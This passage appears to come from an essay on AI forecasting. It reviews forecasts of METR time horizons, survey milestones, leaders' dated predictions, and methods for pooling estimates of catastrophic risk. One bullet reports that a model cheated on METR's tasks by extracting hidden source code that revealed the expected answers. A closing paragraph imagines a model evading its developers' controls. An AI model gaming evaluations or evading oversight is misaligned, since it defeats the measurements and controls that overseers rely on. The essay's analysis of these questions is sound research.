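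That record is now a few years old, and superforecasters seem to have learned from it. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected. Anyone who moves superforecasters' forecast dates earlier because of their 2022 results may be adjusting for a mistake that superforecasters have already corrected.

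### LEAP and the length of tasks AI can finish

METR measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. LEAP asked its members to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

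When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly reached the panel's forecast for the whole year, with more than seven months left.

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours seems to have come from extending the historical trend. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December means doubling about every 216 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at around 210 days and the doubling time during 2025 at around 135 days. He used the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Extending the 2025 trend would have given about 5.6 hours.

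METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures use the 50% horizon, so a working week isn't directly comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours, which refers to the 80% horizon. But if the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after May, it reached between 10 and 11 hours by 20 November. That would be about three times the panel's median for the end of the year, and more than the eight hours that the median expert expected in 2030.

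These horizons are rough measurements:

- METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changes.
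- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples don't mean equal progress.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures.

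The panel's forecast was still wrong, because LEAP asked what METR would measure. But if Naam is right, the panel underestimated AI's performance on a benchmark by much more than it underestimated AI's usefulness in real research.

Individuals who follow the subject closely have guessed both too low and too high. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March a new model had reached around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours, if the horizon was still measurable. In late November the horizon was a working week, which is at the top of her original range but well short of 100 hours, so she may have been too low in January and too high in March. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that the 50% horizon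 might reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was faster than usual, but not nearly fast enough to reach eight hours by then.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

In 2017 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that its respondents expected AI to reach many milestones within a decade, so their forecasts could eventually be tested. That decade is nearly over. For some of the tasks, the table compares what happened with the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of success.

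| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2016 | 2022 | Late: no robot could by then |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Early: chatbots could by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Early: a DeepSeek model beat the top human score in 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Early: AI agents had built a web browser by early 2026 |
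| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem unaided | 2023 | 2050 | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, with some human guidance |

The Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25 years. Most of the tasks AI achieved earlier than forecast are done on a computer, while the late one requires physical manipulation. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that AI researchers have underestimated the speed of progress in software and mathematics, but not in every field.

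The table is also biased towards early arrivals, because a milestone that a survey expected in 2050 can arrive early in 2026 but can't be late until after 2050. It would be fairer to take only the milestones due by now and count how many have arrived. Calibrated 50% dates should produce about as many late arrivals as early ones.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts for individual tasks changed much less than their forecasts for the distant goal of AI that could do every task better than people. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The expected date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year. The expected date for the distant goal moved 13 years closer.

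### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs step by step, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve one of these problems.

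The combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of being able, by 2050, to choose from a list of famous open problems and solve one "without more input from humans". If the chance were the same every year, that would mean about 7% within the first three years. The Riemann proof doesn't strictly qualify, because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But the survey asked when the task would be feasible, which it defined as when a leading lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Given how much Claude contributed to this proof, 2050 looks far too late for a 50% chance of that.

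LEAP's wording fits the event better. Its members estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The survey closed in September 2025, and the proof came 14 months later.

Those figures are close to a base rate that ignores AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many members who gave low probabilities cited this base rate. They also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If LEAP's question depends on the award, a proof from November 2026 will miss the 2027 deadline, and an expert who said 10% for that reason did not misjudge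 AI.

A quarter of the members gave at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so if the proof counts, it favours the optimists by at least 5 to 1. Many of the optimists had relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Members who gave low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was talking about a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equations, so the Riemann proof doesn't settle his claim. But he was a much better guide than the president to how soon AI would matter to these problems.

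Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 and a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030, based on only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the Riemann proof may not count there either.

### Leaders' dated predictions

AI leaders rarely give both a date and a probability for a claim, but some of their best-known predictions are specific enough to check against their original wording.

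| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | Five years, perhaps ten | Missed at five years |
| Musk, 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than humans | Less than five years | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than the smartest human | "Probably next year, within two years" | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of the code | Three to six months | Missed in general, true at some companies |
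| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can figure out "novel insights" will arrive | During 2026 | Correct |

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would overtake them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Deep learning had not overtaken radiologists by 2021, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence has some merit, because AI has become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But students who followed his advice would have avoided a profession that was short of staff.

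Musk's second deadline passed in April 2026. That month, METR's best result for any model was still 80% reliability on software tasks of an hour and a half, which is hard to reconcile with an AI smarter than the smartest human. In January 2026, he had already moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. He always predicts the event a year or two ahead, so a new date from him is of very little use in forecasting when it will happen.

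When Amodei made his prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, he didn't say whose code he meant, and its accuracy depends on that. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, he said the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Google's figure around that time was about half, and the average software firm's was probably lower. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. So he was right about the direction but too early by perhaps a year for the leading companies, and by more for everyone else. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, which no outcome could prove wrong.

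Altman made his prediction in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, and the Riemann proof is enough to make it correct. But it was an easy prediction to get right, because a month before he published it, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to multiply certain matrices, which on a generous reading was already a novel insight. He would deserve far more credit if he had named a Millennium Prize problem that AI would solve.

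### Why there is no fair league table

Suppose a forecaster turns these remarks into probabilities anyway, reading Hinton's "completely obvious" as 95%, Amodei's prediction and Musk's from 2024 as 80% each, and Altman's "likely" as 70%. The average Brier score is then about 0.57, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Counting Amodei's prediction as correct improves the average only to 0.42.

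The tournament's participants look no better by the same method. If each of the four AI results counts as a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts score 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. The leaders, including Musk and Hinton, therefore beat the superforecasters, which is a reason to distrust the scores.

The leaders and the tournament's participants answered different questions. The leaders chose their own topics and nearly always predicted that something would happen soon, so they could easily be too early but almost never too late. The participants faced questions that someone else had written, and AI then surprised nearly everybody. The leaders also used words such as "probably", and a reader had to guess what probabilities they meant. The only common finding is that leaders' famous predictions tend to be too fast and panels' forecasts too slow.

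Fame further distorts leaders' apparent track records. Suppose a company head makes 100 predictions at 70% confidence, and 70 come true. If journalists bring up 40% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, readers will hear about 12 failures and 7 successes, and the leader will appear to be right 37% of the time. A company's own publicity has the opposite bias. In Todd's comparison of forecasts from the previous 18 months, company leaders expected progress only slightly faster than it occurred. That is a better record than the table above shows, and selection may be part of the reason.

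As with risk estimates, it helps to choose the sample before looking up any results, by listing every dated prediction in, for example, a speaker's 2024 interviews. Vague predictions should stay on the list, marked "can't be scored", because a speaker who makes mostly unscorable predictions has a weaker record than the few clear hits suggest.

### From forecasting AI to forecasting catastrophe

Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions has so far not shown whom to believe about the long-range ones, which was one hope for the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing that someone was among the most accurate quarter of participants is almost no help in predicting whether they think AI will kill a tenth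 of humanity.

The test had limited statistical power. With 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and luck on the others, such as those about hydrogen prices, would obscure any link between understanding AI and judging its dangers. A modest link could therefore exist, but nobody has found one. Until somebody does, a good record on short-range questions is no reason to prefer one person's p(doom) to another's.

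The link between accuracy on near-term AI questions and accuracy on AI risk may also be weak. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about AI risk. If two people both expected an olympiad gold medal in 2025, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%, the medal gives no reason to favor either estimate. They disagree about whether people can control very capable systems and how governments would respond, and benchmark scores measure neither. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions is slow and good proxies are "elusive".

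Hinton was right that AI would learn to read scans but wrong about the effect on radiologists, which also depended on hospitals, regulators and the rest of a radiologist's job. Most routes to catastrophe also involve steps between what AI can do and what happens to people. The comparison is limited, though, because an AI system that had escaped human control wouldn't need approval from institutions such as hospitals.

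Skill at predicting capabilities helps with one part of the risk estimate, the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster raises that probability from the 37.5% implied by LEAP's medians to 60% because of the olympiad, the time horizons and the Riemann proof. The panel's overall risk then rises from 5% to 6.8%, and even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. A higher estimate requires a reason to think the panel has underestimated how dangerous rapid progress would be, and Altman's success with "novel insights" doesn't provide one.

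People who worry more than the panel does might reply that experts whom AI keeps surprising don't understand it well, and so can't be trusted to judge its danger. That is a fair reason to hold the panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress less firmly, but it doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low. Someone who underestimates AI's abilities may also underestimate how useful AI will be for defence and for safety research.

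The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which will test forecasts over eight years instead of three. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either answer would again be evidence mainly about the pace of AI progress.

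## Combining the sources into one estimate

No track record shows who estimates the risk of catastrophe well, so a forecaster could give all such estimates no weight. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for something close to that in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024).

### The case for ignoring every number

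Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no reliable theory of it, so estimates of the risk rest only on personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

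They also doubt that a good record on other questions helps. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the first is better. The number is so large partly because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer forecasts.

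They think pooling forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share the same biases. They think the shared bias is upwards, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they say, the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. A forecaster has to allow for errors in both directions, though that rule may be fair in a political debate.

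Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that nothing can correct a p(doom). If cardiologists looked at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, we would doubt them. The essay also borrows the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that people have to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before giving it a probability, and "new technology going wrong" suggests a different number from "species-level catastrophe". The essay argues that averaging the answers only makes them look more sober.

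Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future, implicitly." If a precaution would halve the risk and cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.2%. A government that refuses it is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no official has written down a number. The Cosmos essay answers that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a probability for the next pandemic, by backing several approaches and choosing cheap, reversible steps. That is sensible, but they still have to decide how much to spend.

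In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, argues that risk estimates are easier to check when they are given as numbers. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 45% that day and 70% two weeks later, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could see how much the forecasters had changed their minds. Unlike the target question, however, this one resolved within weeks.

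One of Hickman's examples unintentionally supports her point. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a specific huge cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the person's stated estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead of numbers.

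Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts in public policy but accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. A forecaster who needs a number and gives every source zero weight relies entirely on their own guess, which has the same faults. The objection is a good reason to report a wide range and to distrust the second digit of the estimate.

### Pooling and updating

There are two ways to let a remark change an estimate. Pooling treats it as a second opinion and takes a weighted average in log odds, where w is the weight of the remark:

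> New log odds = (1 − w) × own log odds + w × speaker's log odds

Updating treats the fact that the speaker said it as a piece of evidence:

> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the remark

A pooled estimate always lies between the two numbers that went into it, but an updated estimate can be higher or lower than both. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule is correct given how the sources got their numbers.

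Suppose everyone once put a risk at 5%, and two experts now say 10%. If both have read the same test results, pooling their estimates correctly gives 10%. If each has run a separate test, each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, and combining the evidence raises the estimate to 19%. An easy mistake in this second case is to multiply the two experts' odds together. This gives 1.2%, lower than anybody's estimate, because each expert's 10% already includes the low starting point of 5% and the multiplication counts it twice. Tammet and colleagues correct for this by dividing the product by the starting odds once.

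They also simulated bets to measure how much money using the wrong rule costs a bettor. The table converts some of their results into a typical bettor's wealth after ten bets, as a share of the wealth of someone who knew the true probabilities.

| How the two reports arose | Average the probabilities | Average the log odds | Multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each describes a different case, and only one case applies | 100% | 99% | 55% |
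| Each rests on separate evidence | 54% | 62% | 100% |
| Separate evidence, but both sources exaggerate it twofold in log odds | 90% | 100% | 44% |

In simulations, averaging log odds had the best worst-case performance, so it is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know how the sources are related. But most of the simulated events were about as likely as not, so the results are only a rough guide for an event with a probability of a few percent.

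Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, treat updating as the ideal and pooling as the fallback. To update on a remark, a forecaster needs to know how likely the speaker would be to make it if a catastrophe were coming and if one weren't. Often the forecaster has no idea. Pooling requires only the numbers, but it can waste evidence. For example, one person might see 70 heads in 100 coin tosses and another 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their beliefs about the coin's bias, the result is what 50 heads in 100 tosses would justify. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pooled estimate is right but the confidence in it is too low.

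It makes sense to pool a leader's bare percentage with other estimates if the leader has read the same public arguments as everyone else, and to update the estimate if a remark reveals something new, such as a test result. Doing both with the same remark would count it twice.

### A worked estimate

The calculation needs three inputs, and all of them are assumptions:

1. Slow and rapid AI progress are equally likely.
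2. A third of what a leader means by "really, really badly" would meet the target question, so 25% becomes 8.3%.
3. The remark gets a weight of 0.1.

Under the first assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute's two medians for 2100, 2% and 10%, average to 6%. An ordinary average is correct because only one of the scenarios will happen. The result is slightly above the panel's direct answer of 5%, which is consistent with expecting faster progress than the panel does.

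In log odds, 6% is −2.75 and 8.3% is −2.40. Pooling them gives:

> 0.9 × (−2.75) + 0.1 × (−2.40) = −2.72

That converts back to 6.2%. Without the translation, the leader's 25% has log odds of −1.10, and the pooled estimate is 7.0%.

To update instead, the forecaster has to choose a likelihood ratio. If 60% of leaders would say something like this in a world heading for catastrophe, and 50% would say it in a safe world, the ratio is 1.2 and the 6% estimate rises to 7.1%. If only 20% would say it in a safe world, the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to 16%. A ratio of 3 seems much too high for a number given without reasons, because leaders have many reasons to sound worried in a safe world, and several have given similar figures for years.

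Pooling and updating by a likelihood ratio agree more closely than they seem to. Pooling in 25% at a weight of 0.1 has the same effect on a 6% estimate as a likelihood ratio of 1.18. A forecaster who prefers one method can use the other as a check. Giving an untranslated 25% a weight of 0.5 means treating the remark as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so that weight is less moderate than it may sound.

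### Five leaders who agree

Suppose five leaders all say 25%. If each gets a weight of 0.1, the forecaster's own 6% keeps half the weight, and the untranslated estimate rises to 12.7%. That would be reasonable if the five had reached their numbers independently, but they read the same papers, hire from the same small group of researchers and have heard one another's figures.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. When J sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula is:

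> Equivalent number of independent sources = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, five sources are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent sources. The formula strictly applies to errors in estimates of a quantity, so using it to set weights in log odds is an approximation. The table starts from 6% and multiplies the weight of 0.1 by the equivalent number of independent sources.

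| Correlation between leaders | Five are worth | Estimate, translated (8.3%) | Estimate, untranslated (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 6.2% | 7.0% |

If leaders' estimates have a correlation of 0.8, any number of them together carry at most as much information as 1.25 independent estimates, so a sixth leader who says 25% adds almost nothing.

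Nobody has measured the correlation for AI leaders, but 0.8 is a typical figure for experts in other fields. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from identical information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The formula needs the correlation between experts' mistakes, but some of the agreement in these figures may come from experts all being right. The figure for AI leaders could therefore be lower than 0.8.

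Updating is even more sensitive to dependence. Five independent remarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 243 and would raise a forecaster's estimate from 6% to 94%. If the five are treated as equivalent to only 1.2 independent remarks, the estimate rises to about 19%. Anyone who multiplies likelihood ratios for a list of public statements should be very sure that the speakers aren't repeating one another.

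The same formula applies to panels. If the correlation between panellists is 0.5, LEAP's 300 experts are worth about two independent ones. A panel's size is therefore a poor reason to trust it, and a forecaster adding an expert should look for one who thinks differently. Broomell and Budescu describe work by Robin Hogarth, who found that an extra expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be more useful than one who is individually more accurate. After hearing from several worried company heads, a forecaster would learn more from LeCun or a superforecaster than from another company head.

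### What the panel has already heard

Most of LEAP's members have presumably seen Amodei's and Hinton's figures, so a forecaster who combines the panel's median with the leaders' numbers may be counting the leaders twice. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this situation, in which experts see some of their colleagues' forecasts and revise their own before anyone asks for them. A forecast that every expert has seen can then reach the forecaster through all of them.

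Suppose the panel's 6% estimate already gives a leader's 25% a hypothetical weight of 0.2. The panel would have estimated about 4% if its members had not heard the leader's figure. Adding the leader again at 0.1 brings the leader's total weight to 0.28, nearly three times what the forecaster intended. If the forecaster thinks the leader deserves 0.1 in total, the right estimate is 4.9%, which is lower than the panel's.

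It helps to choose the total weight for a leader's estimate first, then subtract the weight the expert panel has probably already given it. Nobody has measured that amount, so the risk of double counting is a reason to keep the extra weight for a well-known number small. Double counting isn't a concern for a remark made after the survey closed, unless the speaker is only repeating an old figure.

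### Mean, median or log odds

The forecaster also has to decide how to average the answers within a panel. This choice matters because estimates of AI risk vary so widely. In this invented panel, the five original answers are 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 11.2% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Lowest becomes 0.0001% | 11.2% | 5% | 0.8% |
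| Highest becomes 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |

Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Very low answers strongly affect the result, whereas the mean of the probabilities is affected mainly by high ones. The median barely changes with how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which limits the effect of careless answers but also of extreme answers from people with unusually good information.

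The best argument for averaging log odds is that experts sometimes have good reasons for extreme answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster that may be under one of several beds. In a version with three beds, one expert looks under the first, sees nothing and almost rules it out, and another does the same with the second. Averaging their probabilities still gives each checked bed a 25% chance. Averaging log odds, generalized to several outcomes, puts about 95% on the third bed, close to what the two experts would conclude if they talked.

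Random error is another reason to avoid the mean. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that probabilities cannot fall below zero, so errors in low estimates push their average up towards 50%. Suppose two experts should both say 1%, but one gets the odds ten times too high and the other ten times too low, so they say 9.2% and 0.1%. The mean is 4.6%, while averaging the log odds gives the correct 1%.

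*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and only one of them knows the subject, a forecaster who can't tell which should say 5.5%. Averaging log odds gives 3.2%, which is too low. It can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but averaging the log odds for each event gives 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

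Readers of that post disagreed. One imagined nine people who correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. Others reported that medians and averages of log odds have scored better than average probabilities on resolved Metaculus questions. But most of those questions were about less extreme events than the target question, and the forecasters on many of them shared a broad picture of the world.

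The best way to combine experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe depends on why they disagree. If they share a view and their estimates differ because of noise, the median or the average of log odds is better. The mean is better if one camp understands the danger and the other doesn't. The 2023 adversarial collaboration looks more like the second case, since long discussion hardly changed either group's views. Someone who thought the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about 10%, rather than the average of log odds, which gives 1.7%.

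The panel's median could therefore be too low for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss depends on the mean. A forecaster who has the individual answers can calculate all three averages and report how far apart they are. If only the median is available, as with the 2% and 10% in the worked estimate, it is better to say so than to guess the other two.

Some organisers also push a pooled forecast away from 50%. The idea is that experts with separate evidence would be more confident if they could combine it, and Tammet and colleagues note that the adjustment has improved scores in tournaments. For AI risk it is dangerous, because the right direction depends on what the experts believed before they saw their evidence. Multiplying the log odds of 5% by 1.5 gives 1.2%. But if the experts started at 1% and their evidence raised them to 5%, the same reasoning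 means multiplying the log-odds distance from 1% by 1.5, which gives about 11%. Since nobody knows where they started, it is safer not to adjust the pooled forecast.

### Rules for setting the weight

A bare number from a leader could start with a weight of 0.05. Each feature in the first table could then add as much as 0.05, for a maximum weight of 0.3. These figures are a rule of thumb, useful mainly for stopping the forecaster from choosing a weight after seeing how it affects the estimate.

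| What raises a remark's weight | Reason |
|---|---|
| The speaker defines the event and the deadline | The forecaster has less to guess when translating it |
| It contains new information | The panel can't have included it already |
| The speaker has changed their view | A change suggests that they are responding to evidence |
| It costs the speaker something | They probably mean it, though they may be wrong |
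| The speaker gives reasons | The forecaster can check whether they are new |

Amodei's 25% gets perhaps one of these five. He has explained at length why he worries about AI, but not how he arrived at the number, so it gets about 0.1. A leader who said "I thought 5% until we ran this test in March, and here is the result" would get most of them. But the forecaster could then evaluate the test directly, and should update on it instead of pooling the leader's estimate.

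| What lowers a panel's weight | Reason |
|---|---|
| Its event differs from the target question | The forecaster has to translate its answer too |
| Few people replied, or many dropped out | Those who stayed may hold unusual views |
| Members saw well-known estimates before answering | Their answers partly repeat those estimates |
| Members have similar training and sources | Their mistakes will be similar |
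| They could answer only in percentages | Very small probabilities may come out too high |
| The survey predates important news | Members might answer differently now |

A forecaster who gives the panel less weight can shift the difference to another panel, to superforecasters or to their own analysis, rather than to the leaders.

### How much the weight matters

The next table starts from 6% and varies both the weight given to Amodei's remark and the share of his bad outcomes that would count under the target question.

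| Weight | One tenth (2.5%) | One third (8.3%) | One half (12.5%) | Untranslated (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

If Amodei's remark gets a weight between 0.05 and 0.3, the estimate stays between 4.6% and 7.5% under any of the three translations. If only a tenth of the outcomes he fears would kill enough people to count, his implied probability for the target event is lower than the panel's, and giving his remark more weight lowers the estimate.

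The starting point matters more than the exact weight given to leaders' estimates. Using the panel's medians, a forecaster who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20% starts from 3.6%, and one who puts it at 80% starts from 8.4%. The starting point from the 2022 tournament would be 2.1% using the superforecasters or 12% using the domain experts. An hour spent on the pace of AI, or on which panel to trust, will probably improve the estimate more than an hour spent choosing between weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

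I would therefore report the result as a range rather than as 6.2%. If a decision would be the same at 4% and 9%, the forecaster doesn't need a more exact weight. If it would change between them, the forecaster should say which assumption the decision depends on.

### The case for giving insiders more weight

A weight of 0.1 may be too low, because averages undervalue private information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that an average gives full weight to the evidence everybody shares but dilutes what only one person knows.

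Suppose a leader and a panel both start at 2%. Both have seen the same public evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and each also has private evidence with a ratio of 2. Both now say 7.5%, so any average of the two is also 7.5%. But someone who could see all three pieces of evidence would say 14%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios behind both reports would count the public evidence twice and give 25%. A forecaster who sees only the two estimates can't tell how much of the evidence is shared, so they can't choose between these answers without hearing the reasons.

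Company leaders are the most likely to have private evidence, and in Todd's comparison they had the best record on the pace of AI. The panel's larger size adds little because its members' errors overlap. If the correlation between errors is 0.8 among leaders and 0.5 among panellists, five leaders count as 1.2 independent sources and 300 panellists count as two. The leaders as a group should then get about 37% of the weight, assuming that a typical leader is as accurate as a typical panellist and that the two groups don't share errors. With that weight, the worked estimate becomes 6.8% with the translation and 10.6% without it.

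I find this a convincing argument against ignoring leaders, but a less convincing one for adopting their p(doom). Their record of predicting the pace of AI can't justify an estimate above the 10% risk the panel gives if progress is rapid. A higher estimate requires private evidence about the danger itself, such as a model that evaded its developers' controls in a way outsiders hadn't considered possible.

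If a leader has evidence like that, it could justify a likelihood ratio of 3 and an estimate of 16%. But the leader would have to describe it, and the panellists could then consider it too. By the next survey, the panel's estimate would reflect it, so the forecaster should stop counting it separately.
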